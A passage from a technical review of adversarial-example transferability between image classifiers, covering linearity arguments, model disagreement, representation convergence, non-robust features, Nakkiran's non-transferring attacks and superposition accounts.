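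The stretched changes are more informative. If a digit lies 0.06 from both networks' boundaries, a step of 0.1 straight towards the first boundary will also cross the second when the cosine between the directions to the two boundaries exceeds 0.6. By this estimate, the cosine is above 0.6 for nearly all the digits when the two networks share training data, and for at most half of them when they don't. The estimate is rough because networks are not linear and digits lie at different distances from the two boundaries, but it fits moderate similarity between networks trained on separate halves much better than no similarity.

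The choice of budget can reverse a comparison between two families of models. *FlyHack* (2026) measured transfer among 50 models of a fly's visual system, whose wiring follows a map of a real brain, and among ordinary image networks that differed only in their random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training). When each change was scaled to the smallest that fooled its source model, attacks transferred between fly models 15% of the time and between ordinary networks of the same size 29% of the time. Under a fixed budget, the rates were 61% for the fly models and 50% for the ordinary networks. Neither test alone is enough to tell which family is more uniform.

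### Do deep networks make a linear classifier's mistakes?

Goodfellow and colleagues expected deep networks to fail alike because each one resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They tested this by looking at which wrong digit each model chose. They made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network, in which each unit returns the largest of several weighted sums, and gave them to two simpler models. One was softmax regression, a linear classifier that computes a weighted sum for each of the ten digits and picks the highest. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern and so is much less linear.

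On the images that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as maxout 54.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Most of that difference arises because the RBF network was fooled less often. On the images that fooled both maxout and the other model, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit as maxout 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second gives the transfer rates: about 65% of the images that fooled maxout also fooled softmax regression, and about 29% also fooled the RBF network.

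Random guessing among the nine wrong digits would produce a match 11% of the time, but that baseline is too low for judging the 84.6% agreement because some digits look alike. Any model that has learned to read digits will tend to mistake a 4 for a 9 rather than a 0. The RBF network gives a better idea of how much agreement to expect from a model that isn't very linear. It matched the deep network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time and softmax regression's 53.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues infer from the second figure that the RBF network also has a strong linear component, but it seems at least as likely that any two competent digit readers would agree a little over half the time. If so, only the 30 points between 54.3% and 84.6% are evidence of linearity.

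Even those 30 points have another possible explanation. A deep network and a linear classifier could pick the same wrong digit because both rely on the same pixel patterns, regardless of the shape of the function they use to combine them. And if the examples came from the fast gradient sign method, as most in the paper did, the test is biased towards a positive result, because that method finds changes that work on a linear approximation of the network.

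More direct evidence comes from a single image of a 4. The researchers moved it step by step along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, far past the point of misclassification, and recorded the maxout network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of distances. This is good evidence that this kind of network is close to linear along this kind of line. However, none of these tests varied the training data. According to the hypothesis, the linear stand-in is also much the same whatever sample the network is trained on, and the experiment with the two halves remains the better test of that claim.

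### How often networks agree on ordinary inputs

Two models that each have error rate e on typical inputs can disagree on anywhere from none of those inputs to a fraction 2e of them. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) measured where deep networks fall in this range, using 100 copies of a standard image network. Each copy learned from a sample of 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When the copies learned from separate pictures, they were wrong on 34.1% of new pictures on average and disagreed with each other on 35.4%.

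Even networks trained on identical pictures disagreed surprisingly often. Copies that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of their predictions, with an error rate of 33.7%. Copies that started with the same weights but saw the pictures in a different order disagreed on 30.2%.

Sharing training data lowered disagreement on ordinary pictures by only about five points, but among the MNIST networks it raised the transfer of stretched attacks from at most half to nearly all. The comparison is loose because the pictures and networks differ, but the algebra for linear classifiers would predict this pattern. Any large sample determines how a model should treat typical inputs, while the model's behaviour on unusual inputs depends more on the particular sample.

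Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why disagreement is so close to error, and with two labels the proof is short. If 80% of a large pool of trained models answer "3" on an input and the rest answer "7", two models drawn at random disagree on it with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If the pool is well calibrated, 80% of all such inputs really are 3s and the rest are 7s. A random model is wrong on the 3s 20% of the time and on the 7s 80% of the time, so its error rate is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. For any other share q, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so they are also equal over all inputs together.

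With two labels, the equality between disagreement rate and error rate means that two models share about half their mistakes. If each model is wrong on 10% of inputs and they disagree on 10%, then each is wrong alone on 5%, because they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Both are therefore wrong on the other 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 1%.

With more than two labels, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the same calculation gives only a minimum for how often both are wrong. In a typical pair of the CIFAR-10 networks trained on separate pictures, both networks misclassified at least 16.4% of new pictures, compared with the 11.6% expected if their mistakes were independent. For networks trained on the same pictures from different starting weights, the minimum is 18.4%.

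Disagreement and error are nearly equal only on average across inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal, who first reported the near-equality, found that models disagree more often than they err on many inputs and err more often than they disagree on many others, and that the two groups happen to balance. They therefore rejected the explanation that every model gets the easy inputs right and guesses on the rest, since disagreement would then equal error on each input. With two labels, an input belongs to the second group when more than half of the models get it wrong, so models share mistakes even without an attacker.

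Calibration describes this balance without explaining where it comes from. Kirsch and Gal show that the disagreement rate is the error rate predicted by how a pool of models splits its votes. Their theorem does not refer to the models' weights or require more than one model, so it does not explain why separately trained networks resemble each other. The result can also break down when the inputs change. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. Disagreement and error stayed nearly equal under many of these shifts, but not when networks pretrained on ImageNet went from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. Adversarial examples are a far more extreme shift. If an attack makes every model in the pool give the same wrong answer, the disagreement rate is zero while the error rate is 100%.

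*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 well-known ImageNet classifiers of many designs. It counted two models as similar on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, pairs were similar on 85% of images, compared with 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Since average accuracy was 75.6%, both models in a typical pair were wrong on about 17% of images, while independent mistakes would give 5% or 6%. So roughly two-thirds of one model's mistakes were also the other's.

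The measure treats two models as alike even when they give different wrong labels from ImageNet's thousand. If the official label of a photograph is wrong, every model that recognises the object correctly appears to share a mistake. All these models come from the same benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about separate training data, but it does show that models with different designs still share most of their mistakes.

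### Comparing functions instead of weights

Showing that the two networks agree on ordinary inputs is easier than showing that this agreement implies similar weights. The second claim needs restating before anyone can test it on deep networks, because a network's weights are partly arbitrary.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units (units whose outputs feed later units) can compute the same function with very different weights. In one version, the first hidden unit returns the first input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same for the second input, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. Its six weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Swapping the hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Both versions return the same answer for every input, but the cosine similarity of their weights is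 −0.5.

In general, a network with one hidden layer computes v·σ(Wx), where W holds the weights into the hidden units, σ is the nonlinear step that each unit applies, and v holds the weights out. For any reordering P of the units,

v·σ(Wx) = (Pv)·σ(PWx).

Network A in the MNIST experiment has two layers of 100 hidden units. The units within each layer can be reordered without changing the network's function, which gives 100! × 100!, or about 10³¹⁶, possible orderings. Training doesn't favor any one ordering, so two runs that learn exactly the same function will almost certainly end up with different lists of weights. In a network like the tiny one above, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves every answer unchanged.

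This weakens a well-known objection to the original claim as much as the claim itself. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recounts that Goodfellow and colleagues relied on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they explained transfer by alignment with the weight vector, and that Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that the explanation fails on ImageNet. But one would expect dissimilar weights even from networks that compute the same function, and networks of different designs don't have matching lists of weights to compare.

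The right substitute for the weight vector is the input gradient, which lists how fast the network's error rises as each pixel gets brighter. For a linear classifier, it points along the weight vector or directly opposite to it at every input. For a deep network, it varies between images but doesn't depend on how the hidden units are arranged. The cosine formula still holds for very small changes, so a tiny step along one network's gradient raises the other network's error in proportion to the cosine between the two gradients at that image. The claim for deep networks should therefore be that networks trained on different samples have similar input gradients at typical inputs.

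Recent measurements do not support this for ordinary networks in general. In *FlyHack*, which compared only six networks, the gradients of same-size image networks with different seeds were not aligned (their average cosine was −0.08), but half of the attacks transferred under the fixed budget. Either the gradient at the unaltered input is a poor guide to how a network responds to a full-budget change, or these networks are vulnerable in so many directions that an attacker does not need to find a common one. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity in which parts of the input ordinary classifiers are most sensitive to, and little transfer of attacks between them.

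### Alignment before learning

The gradients of two networks can align strongly under some training settings, and one experiment shows that this alignment can be unrelated to generalisation. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair had different random starting weights and saw different batches of 128 pictures. After every training step, BenShmuel computed the most damaging direction for each network on 100 test pictures and measured the angle between the two directions.

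Before training, the angle was close to 90°, as expected for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. (The smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs was 85.3°.) After a single step it fell below 40°, though both networks were still no better than chance. One network's accuracy began to improve at the third step and the other's at the tenth. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, behaved similarly, and so did a larger network trained to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

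BenShmuel traces the effect to how training changes the first layer. Each training step adds a mixture of the pictures in the batch to the incoming weights of each unit in that layer. These mixtures resemble each other even when the pictures are different, probably because all photographs have a lot in common, such as broad areas of light and dark. The angle between the changes in two networks averaged about 74°, compared with about 89° for unrelated directions. If the first step is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, both networks end up with first-layer weights that point in similar directions, and their most damaging directions are also similar.

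The size of the step depends on settings that have little to do with the data. The Adam method rescales the changes so that its first step moves nearly every weight by the same fixed amount. This is usually a much larger move than plain gradient descent would make, so the effect is stronger. The effect can also last. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell aeroplanes from cars at two learning rates. All of them reached about the same accuracy, but the pairs trained at the larger rate stayed much more closely aligned.

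So similar weaknesses can appear before a network has learned anything useful, and networks that generalise equally well can differ widely in how similar their weaknesses are. Both findings count against the explanation that networks share weaknesses "simply because machine learning algorithms are able to generalize". However, the angles may overstate the similarity, because BenShmuel subtracted any angle above 90° from 180°, so that 150° counts as 30°. Two networks whose most damaging directions are nearly opposite therefore appear closely aligned, although an attack on one would make the other more accurate.

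In the companion paper *Meet You Halfway*, BenShmuel (2022) proposes a more ambitious explanation for why networks converge. It holds that training moves a network toward the boundary that captures as much as possible of the overall difference between two classes, and that for natural data only one boundary does this well. Networks with different designs and samples would then find roughly the same boundary and fail on the same inputs. BenShmuel proves that, unless the data have a special symmetry, there cannot be two equally good boundaries such that the shortest paths to them from each training input are at right angles, and assumes that natural data lack this symmetry. The proof does not rule out equally good boundaries that differ by smaller angles.

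This remains a conjecture about what training does. Tanay and colleagues had built digit classifiers with identical accuracy and very different weak directions, so other solutions exist. The conjecture holds only if training avoids them, which BenShmuel supports with informal arguments and experiments. It is also hard to reconcile with the results from the MNIST halves, because C should share far more with A and B than it does if one solution dominated.

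### Are internal representations converging?

A network's inner layers turn each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before the network gives an answer. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader and still disputed version of the same idea. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if one learned from photographs and another from text. If that is true, training on separate halves of one dataset would be a very small difference by comparison.

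Representations are arbitrary in the same way as weights, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. One measure takes each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counts how many are also among its ten nearest in the other. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. Huh and colleagues found that such scores rise as models get better.

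Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of this rise is an artefact. Larger models have longer representations, which can look similar by chance when compared on only about a thousand test inputs. They also have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, this gives more opportunities for a match by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly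 agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how far apart inputs are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because the shared-neighbour measure is local and also ignores exact distances. The paper adds a measure that covers the whole dataset but still ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. This agreement also grew with model ability and remained after the correction. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the agreement, both locally and across the whole dataset.

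Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, cast doubt on parts of both results. The tree used in the global measure always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that the models shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. They also found that the correction can erase a trend when researchers pick the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict without comparing any two models, using only each model's own representations. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with size. They regard convergence across the whole representation as an open question, which seems right, though every side has found that models agree on near neighbours.

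Shi and colleagues also studied separately trained models, using a linear network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which is simple enough to analyse fully. The network's output stays the same if the compressed numbers are mixed in any reversible way, provided the reconstruction step undoes the mixing. Two runs can therefore compute the same function while placing inputs at different distances from each other, and the training procedure determines whether the distances match. This is a more general form of the reordering problem. The theory does not yet transfer well to ordinary networks, where several of its predictions failed.

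The outcome of this dispute has limited bearing on shared weaknesses, because these measures all compare models on ordinary inputs. The two digit classifiers from the previous section have weights w + ku and w − ku, where real digits have no component along the direction u. If we treat each classifier's score as its representation, the two representations are identical on real digits. They have the same neighbours and the same distances, so the classifiers pass even the strictest test of convergence. Yet when k is large, an attack that fools one classifier makes the other more confident of the right answer.

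## Learning from images that look mislabelled

Two models can give the same output on every ordinary input and still be fooled by opposite attacks, so comparing them on ordinary inputs cannot show whether they share weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead trained a second network on the faint changes that fool a first one, to test whether those changes have anything in common with the real differences between classes of image.

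The researchers first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they chose a target class and changed the pixels slightly until the network returned that class. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps towards the target class and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. The limit was an overall length of 0.5, or about two of the 256 brightness levels per pixel value if the change is spread evenly over the image. Finally, they relabelled each altered photograph with its target class, so a photograph that clearly shows a frog might now be labelled "horse".

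They made two versions of this training set. One used random target classes. The other moved every class to the next one on the list, so every frog was labelled "horse" and every horse "ship". They trained a network from scratch on each version and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels. They repeated the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

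| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories are breeds of dog. If the test set keeps those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. The CIFAR-10 result also held up on a newer set of test photographs, where the network trained with random labels scored 55% and the one trained with fixed labels scored 44%.

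### Where the accuracy comes from

The fixed relabelling is the more informative version. Every frog in that training set has the label "horse", so a network that relied on what people can see would classify a normal frog as a horse and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The new network got 43.7% right. Only the changes the researchers made to the frogs could have taught it to connect real horses with the label "horse", so those changes must contain some pattern that is also more common in normal photographs of horses than in other photographs.

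Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful, but its average does not stay positive under this attack.

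Suppose digits have only two pixels, which vary independently. The first averages +1 in 7s and −1 in 3s, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 in 7s and −0.1 in 3s, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The first pixel alone identifies 84% of digits, and the second identifies practically all of them. The best linear rule weights each pixel by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1,000. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.2 has little effect on the first, but can move the second from +0.1 to −0.1, its average in 3s.

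If we attack every digit this way and swap the labels, an altered 7 has a first pixel near +1, a second pixel near −0.1 and the label "3". An altered 3 has the opposite values and the label "7". A classifier trained on these digits learns weights of about −1 and 1,000, which give it a false rule about the first pixel and a true one about the second. It gives a normal 7 a score of about −1 + 100 = 99 and correctly returns "7".

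In real photographs, the false and true rules influence the network's answers more equally. The network trained on CIFAR-10 with fixed relabelling assigned 43.7% of normal photographs to their true class and 16.2% to the next class on the list. Ilyas and colleagues also built the relabelled set with an adversarially trained network, which is fooled much less often by changes of this size. A new network trained on that set assigned 5.8% to the true class and 65.5% to the next class. Without the fragile patterns, it learned the wrong association between visible content and label.

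The random version gives higher accuracy, but some of that accuracy may come from robust features, as Gabriel Goh pointed out in a published discussion of the paper. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. After the attack, images labelled "cat" have a slightly higher average value than images labelled "dog", so a network can learn the robust feature from the difference. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in *Discussion and Author Responses*, and say they designed the fixed version partly to rule this out. In that version, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of at least 0.9, so a network that relied on the feature would tend to mistake ordinary cats for dogs.

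### From fragile patterns to transfer

If accurate models rely on the same fragile patterns, an attack that reverses those patterns should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed relabelled set, which they had made with a ResNet-50 network, and measured its accuracy on normal photographs. They also trained each design in the ordinary way and measured how often adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled it. The more accurate a design was after training on the relabelled set, the more often the adversarial examples fooled its ordinarily trained version.

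Five designs is a small sample, and some of them may simply process images more like ResNet-50 does. Even so, they must share with ResNet-50 some patterns that really predict the label, because similar processing alone would not produce good accuracy on normal photographs.

Unlike the 2014 argument, this explanation does not require deep networks to resemble linear classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues describe a classifier as a weighted sum of features, but each feature can be any function of the pixels, however nonlinear. Two networks resemble each other because both have learned the same useful patterns from their data.

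Training for accuracy doesn't favour patterns that people can see. If a fragile pattern generalises, so that it predicts the labels of new images, it belongs to the data distribution and a second person's sample will contain it too. In the two-pixel example, two people with 1,000 digits each would estimate the second weight to within about 5% of 1,000, so an attack on one classifier would fool the other.

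This also qualifies the earlier conclusion that attacks along directions of low variation often fail to transfer. The second pixel varies very little, but nearly all its variation goes with the label, so models trained on different large samples give it about the same weight. Chance determines the weights only where the variation is both small and unrelated to the label.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether removing fragile patterns from the data removes the weakness. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated one and altered it until the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered photograph the first one's label. They wanted a training set in which only the features used by this robust network predict the label. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on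 normal photographs and 48.2% under attack with a budget of 0.25. A network trained on the original photographs had 4.5% accuracy under the same attack. When they built the training set using an ordinary network instead of the robust one, accuracy under attack was 0.8%. The weakness therefore depends heavily on the data, even when the training method stays the same.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

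Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a source network on CIFAR-10, and then ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Nakkiran altered each photograph so that the source network returned the target class while the other ten went on returning the true class. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

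where L is a network's error, f is the source network, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the target class and y the true class. Standard PGD minimises only the first term. The second penalises any change that would also mislead the other networks.

Nakkiran tested the altered photographs on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with the same photographs.

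| Attack and budget | Source network returns target class | Fresh network returns target class | Network trained on relabelled set returns true class | Network trained on relabelled set returns next class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, overall length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
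| Nakkiran's, overall length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks fool the source network almost every time, but Nakkiran's hardly ever transfers, even to a network of the same design trained on the same photographs. The weaknesses it exploits must come from chance elements of a single training run, such as the starting weights. A new network trained on images altered by this attack also learns nothing useful about normal photographs.

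The data in Nakkiran's other example contains no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can resist changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A deep network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, could be fooled by changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. Here overfitting causes the weakness, as the older account holds. As with the linear models that fit noisy labels exactly, attacks that exploit it should not reliably transfer between models trained on separate samples.

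Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that some do, and that fixing a model's accidental faults will not remove those. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because the examples that fail to transfer are also the ones models learn nothing useful from. When they added Nakkiran's attack to their comparison of the five designs, it fell on the same trend line. This answers the objection as far as transfer is concerned.

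They are less convincing when they argue that networks trained on the fixed relabelled set follow the fragile patterns more than the visible ones. This held in their own experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%. But when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a per-pixel budget, standard PGD gave the opposite result, 23.7% to 40.4%, so the preference depends on the attack and perhaps on details of training.

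Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has such features. With handwritten digits, any robust feature becomes non-robust if you add to it 100 times the ink in an always-blank corner pixel. The new feature is just as useful on real digits, but a trace of ink in the corner can reverse it.

The relabelling experiment can distinguish such artificial features from real patterns. Suppose an attacker uses the corner pixel to fool a classifier, then relabels the altered digits. A new classifier trained on them could learn that corner ink matters, but normal digits have no ink there, so it would have to classify them by their visible shapes. It has learned those shapes with the labels reversed, so it would get nearly every normal digit wrong. Engstrom and colleagues make essentially this argument in reply to a similar example from Goh.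 The argument also applies to the classifiers that Tanay and colleagues built, which have large weights on directions in which digits barely vary.

### Is the new network copying the old one?

Eric Wallace raised a different objection in the same discussion. The new labels are the first network's answers, so training on them is a kind of distillation, and the second network may just be copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the second network cannot be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If it is copying features, that is consistent with their claim, since a copied feature helps on normal photographs only if it predicts the labels of those photographs.

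*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the result to decision boundaries rather than fragile features. Each altered image has a label that matches its side of the first network's boundary, so a new network that fits these images can end up with a similar boundary and classify normal images correctly. The paper illustrates this with two networks whose boundaries look very similar, but both networks also started from the same random weights, which would favour similarity.

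Nakkiran's results are hard to explain by consistent labels alone. Those altered photographs also fooled the source network about 99% of the time, and their labels also matched its predictions, but a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the normal classes. The direction in which an image is changed must therefore matter, as well as which side of the boundary it ends up on.

### Why learning from perturbations works

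The two-cloud example from the section on linear classifiers gives a simple case in which one can calculate the result. There, averaging the label times the input produces the weight vector. Let w be the first classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. An attacker gives each input x a random new label t, either +1 or −1, and moves the input a distance ε towards that label by adding εtw. A second person then averages t times the altered input. Since t² = 1, each term is

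t(x + εtw) = tx + εw.

The random labels are unrelated to the inputs, so tx averages towards zero, while εw is the same for every input. The new weight vector is therefore εw plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 1, the new classifier has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the first. It gets about 97% of normal inputs right, even though its training labels were random and most of the changes to the inputs were too small to alter the first classifier's answer.

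Learning is harder with fixed relabelling, where t is always −y. The first term no longer cancels. It averages to the negative of the original weight vector, which has a length of about 2, so the new classifier is right only if ε is more than about 2. A change that large moves a typical input across the boundary. Fixed relabelling can succeed with smaller changes only if the data also contain separate fragile features, like the second pixel in the earlier example.

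*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, trained for a very long time on inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The new network's decision boundary depends on one term from the mislabelled images and another from the perturbations. With random labels and enough images, the perturbation term outweighs the image term for most test images. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few particular training images. The proof also covers perturbations added to random noise, so a network can learn to classify real images without training on any.

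*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, removes the condition on the inputs and allows any data distribution. It shows that each perturbation is close to a weighted sum of all the training images, with images of one class added and those of the other subtracted. The new network then agrees with the original on any input far enough from both boundaries, provided that the main terms behind the two networks' scores have the same sign. The paper also cites accuracies of 92% on MNIST and 77% on CIFAR-10 from learning on perturbed images, compared with the original 63.3% on CIFAR-10.

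If the weights are roughly equal, this weighted sum points along the difference between the average images of the two classes. Two large samples have nearly the same averages, so attacks should transfer between networks trained on separate samples, and do so more reliably as the samples grow. But the sum also includes what is peculiar to each training image. When the images are exactly perpendicular, a single perturbation can contain information about every one of them. Networks trained on the same images would then have extra weaknesses in common, as Szegedy and colleagues found with MNIST.

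Both proofs, however, depend on the network being nearly linear. The networks in the first paper have a linear boundary, and those in the second are so wide that their weights barely move during training, which makes them behave almost linearly. The theory therefore explains the relabelling result only for networks that the 2014 argument about linear resemblance would also cover. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation was attractive because it did not need linearity, but nobody has yet proved it for networks that are not nearly linear. The proofs are also mainly about random labels. For fixed relabelling, the first paper has to assume that ordinary networks focus on non-robust features.

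### Features packed into too few dimensions

A newer explanation traces the weakness to the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units can hold 20 features in perpendicular directions without any of them affecting the others. It can hold a hundred if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few features are active at once. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

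aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The second part is interference. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, so that their interference adds up to a large false reading.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as estimated by a second network that splits that stage's activity into separate features. They have no way to change superposition directly in a full-sized network, and they acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the weakness it causes there.

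*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives a prediction about transfer. Each input in its artificial task contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network instead had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

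With compression, the angles between the class directions vᵢ determine the most damaging change. To push an input from class j to class k, the attacker changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ). The attacks that PGD found matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Rotating all the directions together leaves these products unchanged, so two networks have the same best attacks if the angles between their class directions are the same.

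Whether two networks learn the same angles between features depends on which features tend to occur together in the data. Features that often occur together end up in directions that interfere little, so stronger correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. Attacks transferred between networks with different random seeds 5% of the time when the classes were independent, 33% when the classes came in linked pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

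The 5% figure is direct evidence against the claim that generalisation alone makes models share weaknesses. The networks were more than 95% accurate on the same kind of data, but attacks almost never transferred. Tanay and colleagues had to build their counterexamples deliberately, whereas these networks came from ordinary training.

Natural images seem to be closer to the strongly correlated case. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output and measured how much each pair of classes overlapped in it. The overlaps were very similar across random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on four datasets, and similar classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie close together. But the overlaps predicted the form of the attacks well only when the layer was very narrow. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between overlaps and attacks was 0.89 with two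 units, which reduced accuracy to 58.7%, but only 0.16 with ten units, one for each class. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't the only cause.

Superposition is compatible with the relabelling result. If the class directions have equal lengths, the formula always adds some real evidence for the target class, along with changes to unrelated classes, and a new network can learn from that evidence. The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say it depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues say the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

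*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to combine the two accounts by arguing that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops storing non-robust features. The test used 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and the adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the faint ones. But the set-up made this outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while no faint feature could exceed 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any faint feature, and a network trained against such attacks would gain little by storing it.

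### What to expect from separate training sets

These accounts make different predictions about networks trained on separate samples from the same source. If the shared weaknesses come from patterns that predict labels throughout the data distribution, using separate samples should reduce transfer only a little once the samples are large enough to reveal those patterns. Superposition predicts something similar when the features in the data are strongly correlated, because two large samples have nearly the same correlations. It also predicts less transfer if the second network learns from a source with different correlations, even if the classes are the same. The weaknesses that Nakkiran isolated should not transfer whether the second network's data come from the same source or a different one.

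The networks trained on halves of MNIST do not fit any one of these predictions, because their stretched attacks transferred between networks trained on different halves, but far more often between networks trained on the same half. The CIFAR-10 networks all learned from the same photographs, so those experiments cannot separate patterns common to the whole data distribution from patterns that appear by chance in one sample.

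A variation on Nakkiran's attack could distinguish accidents of the training data from real patterns. The attacker would look for image changes that fool several networks trained on one half of the data but not networks trained on the other half. If these changes exploit accidents of the first half, they should also fool other networks trained on that half, but a new network trained on the changed and relabelled images should do badly on normal images. If the new network did well, the changes would contain real patterns that only one group of networks had learned to use, even though both groups had learned the same task.

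## Accurate models with different weaknesses: digits with an added cue

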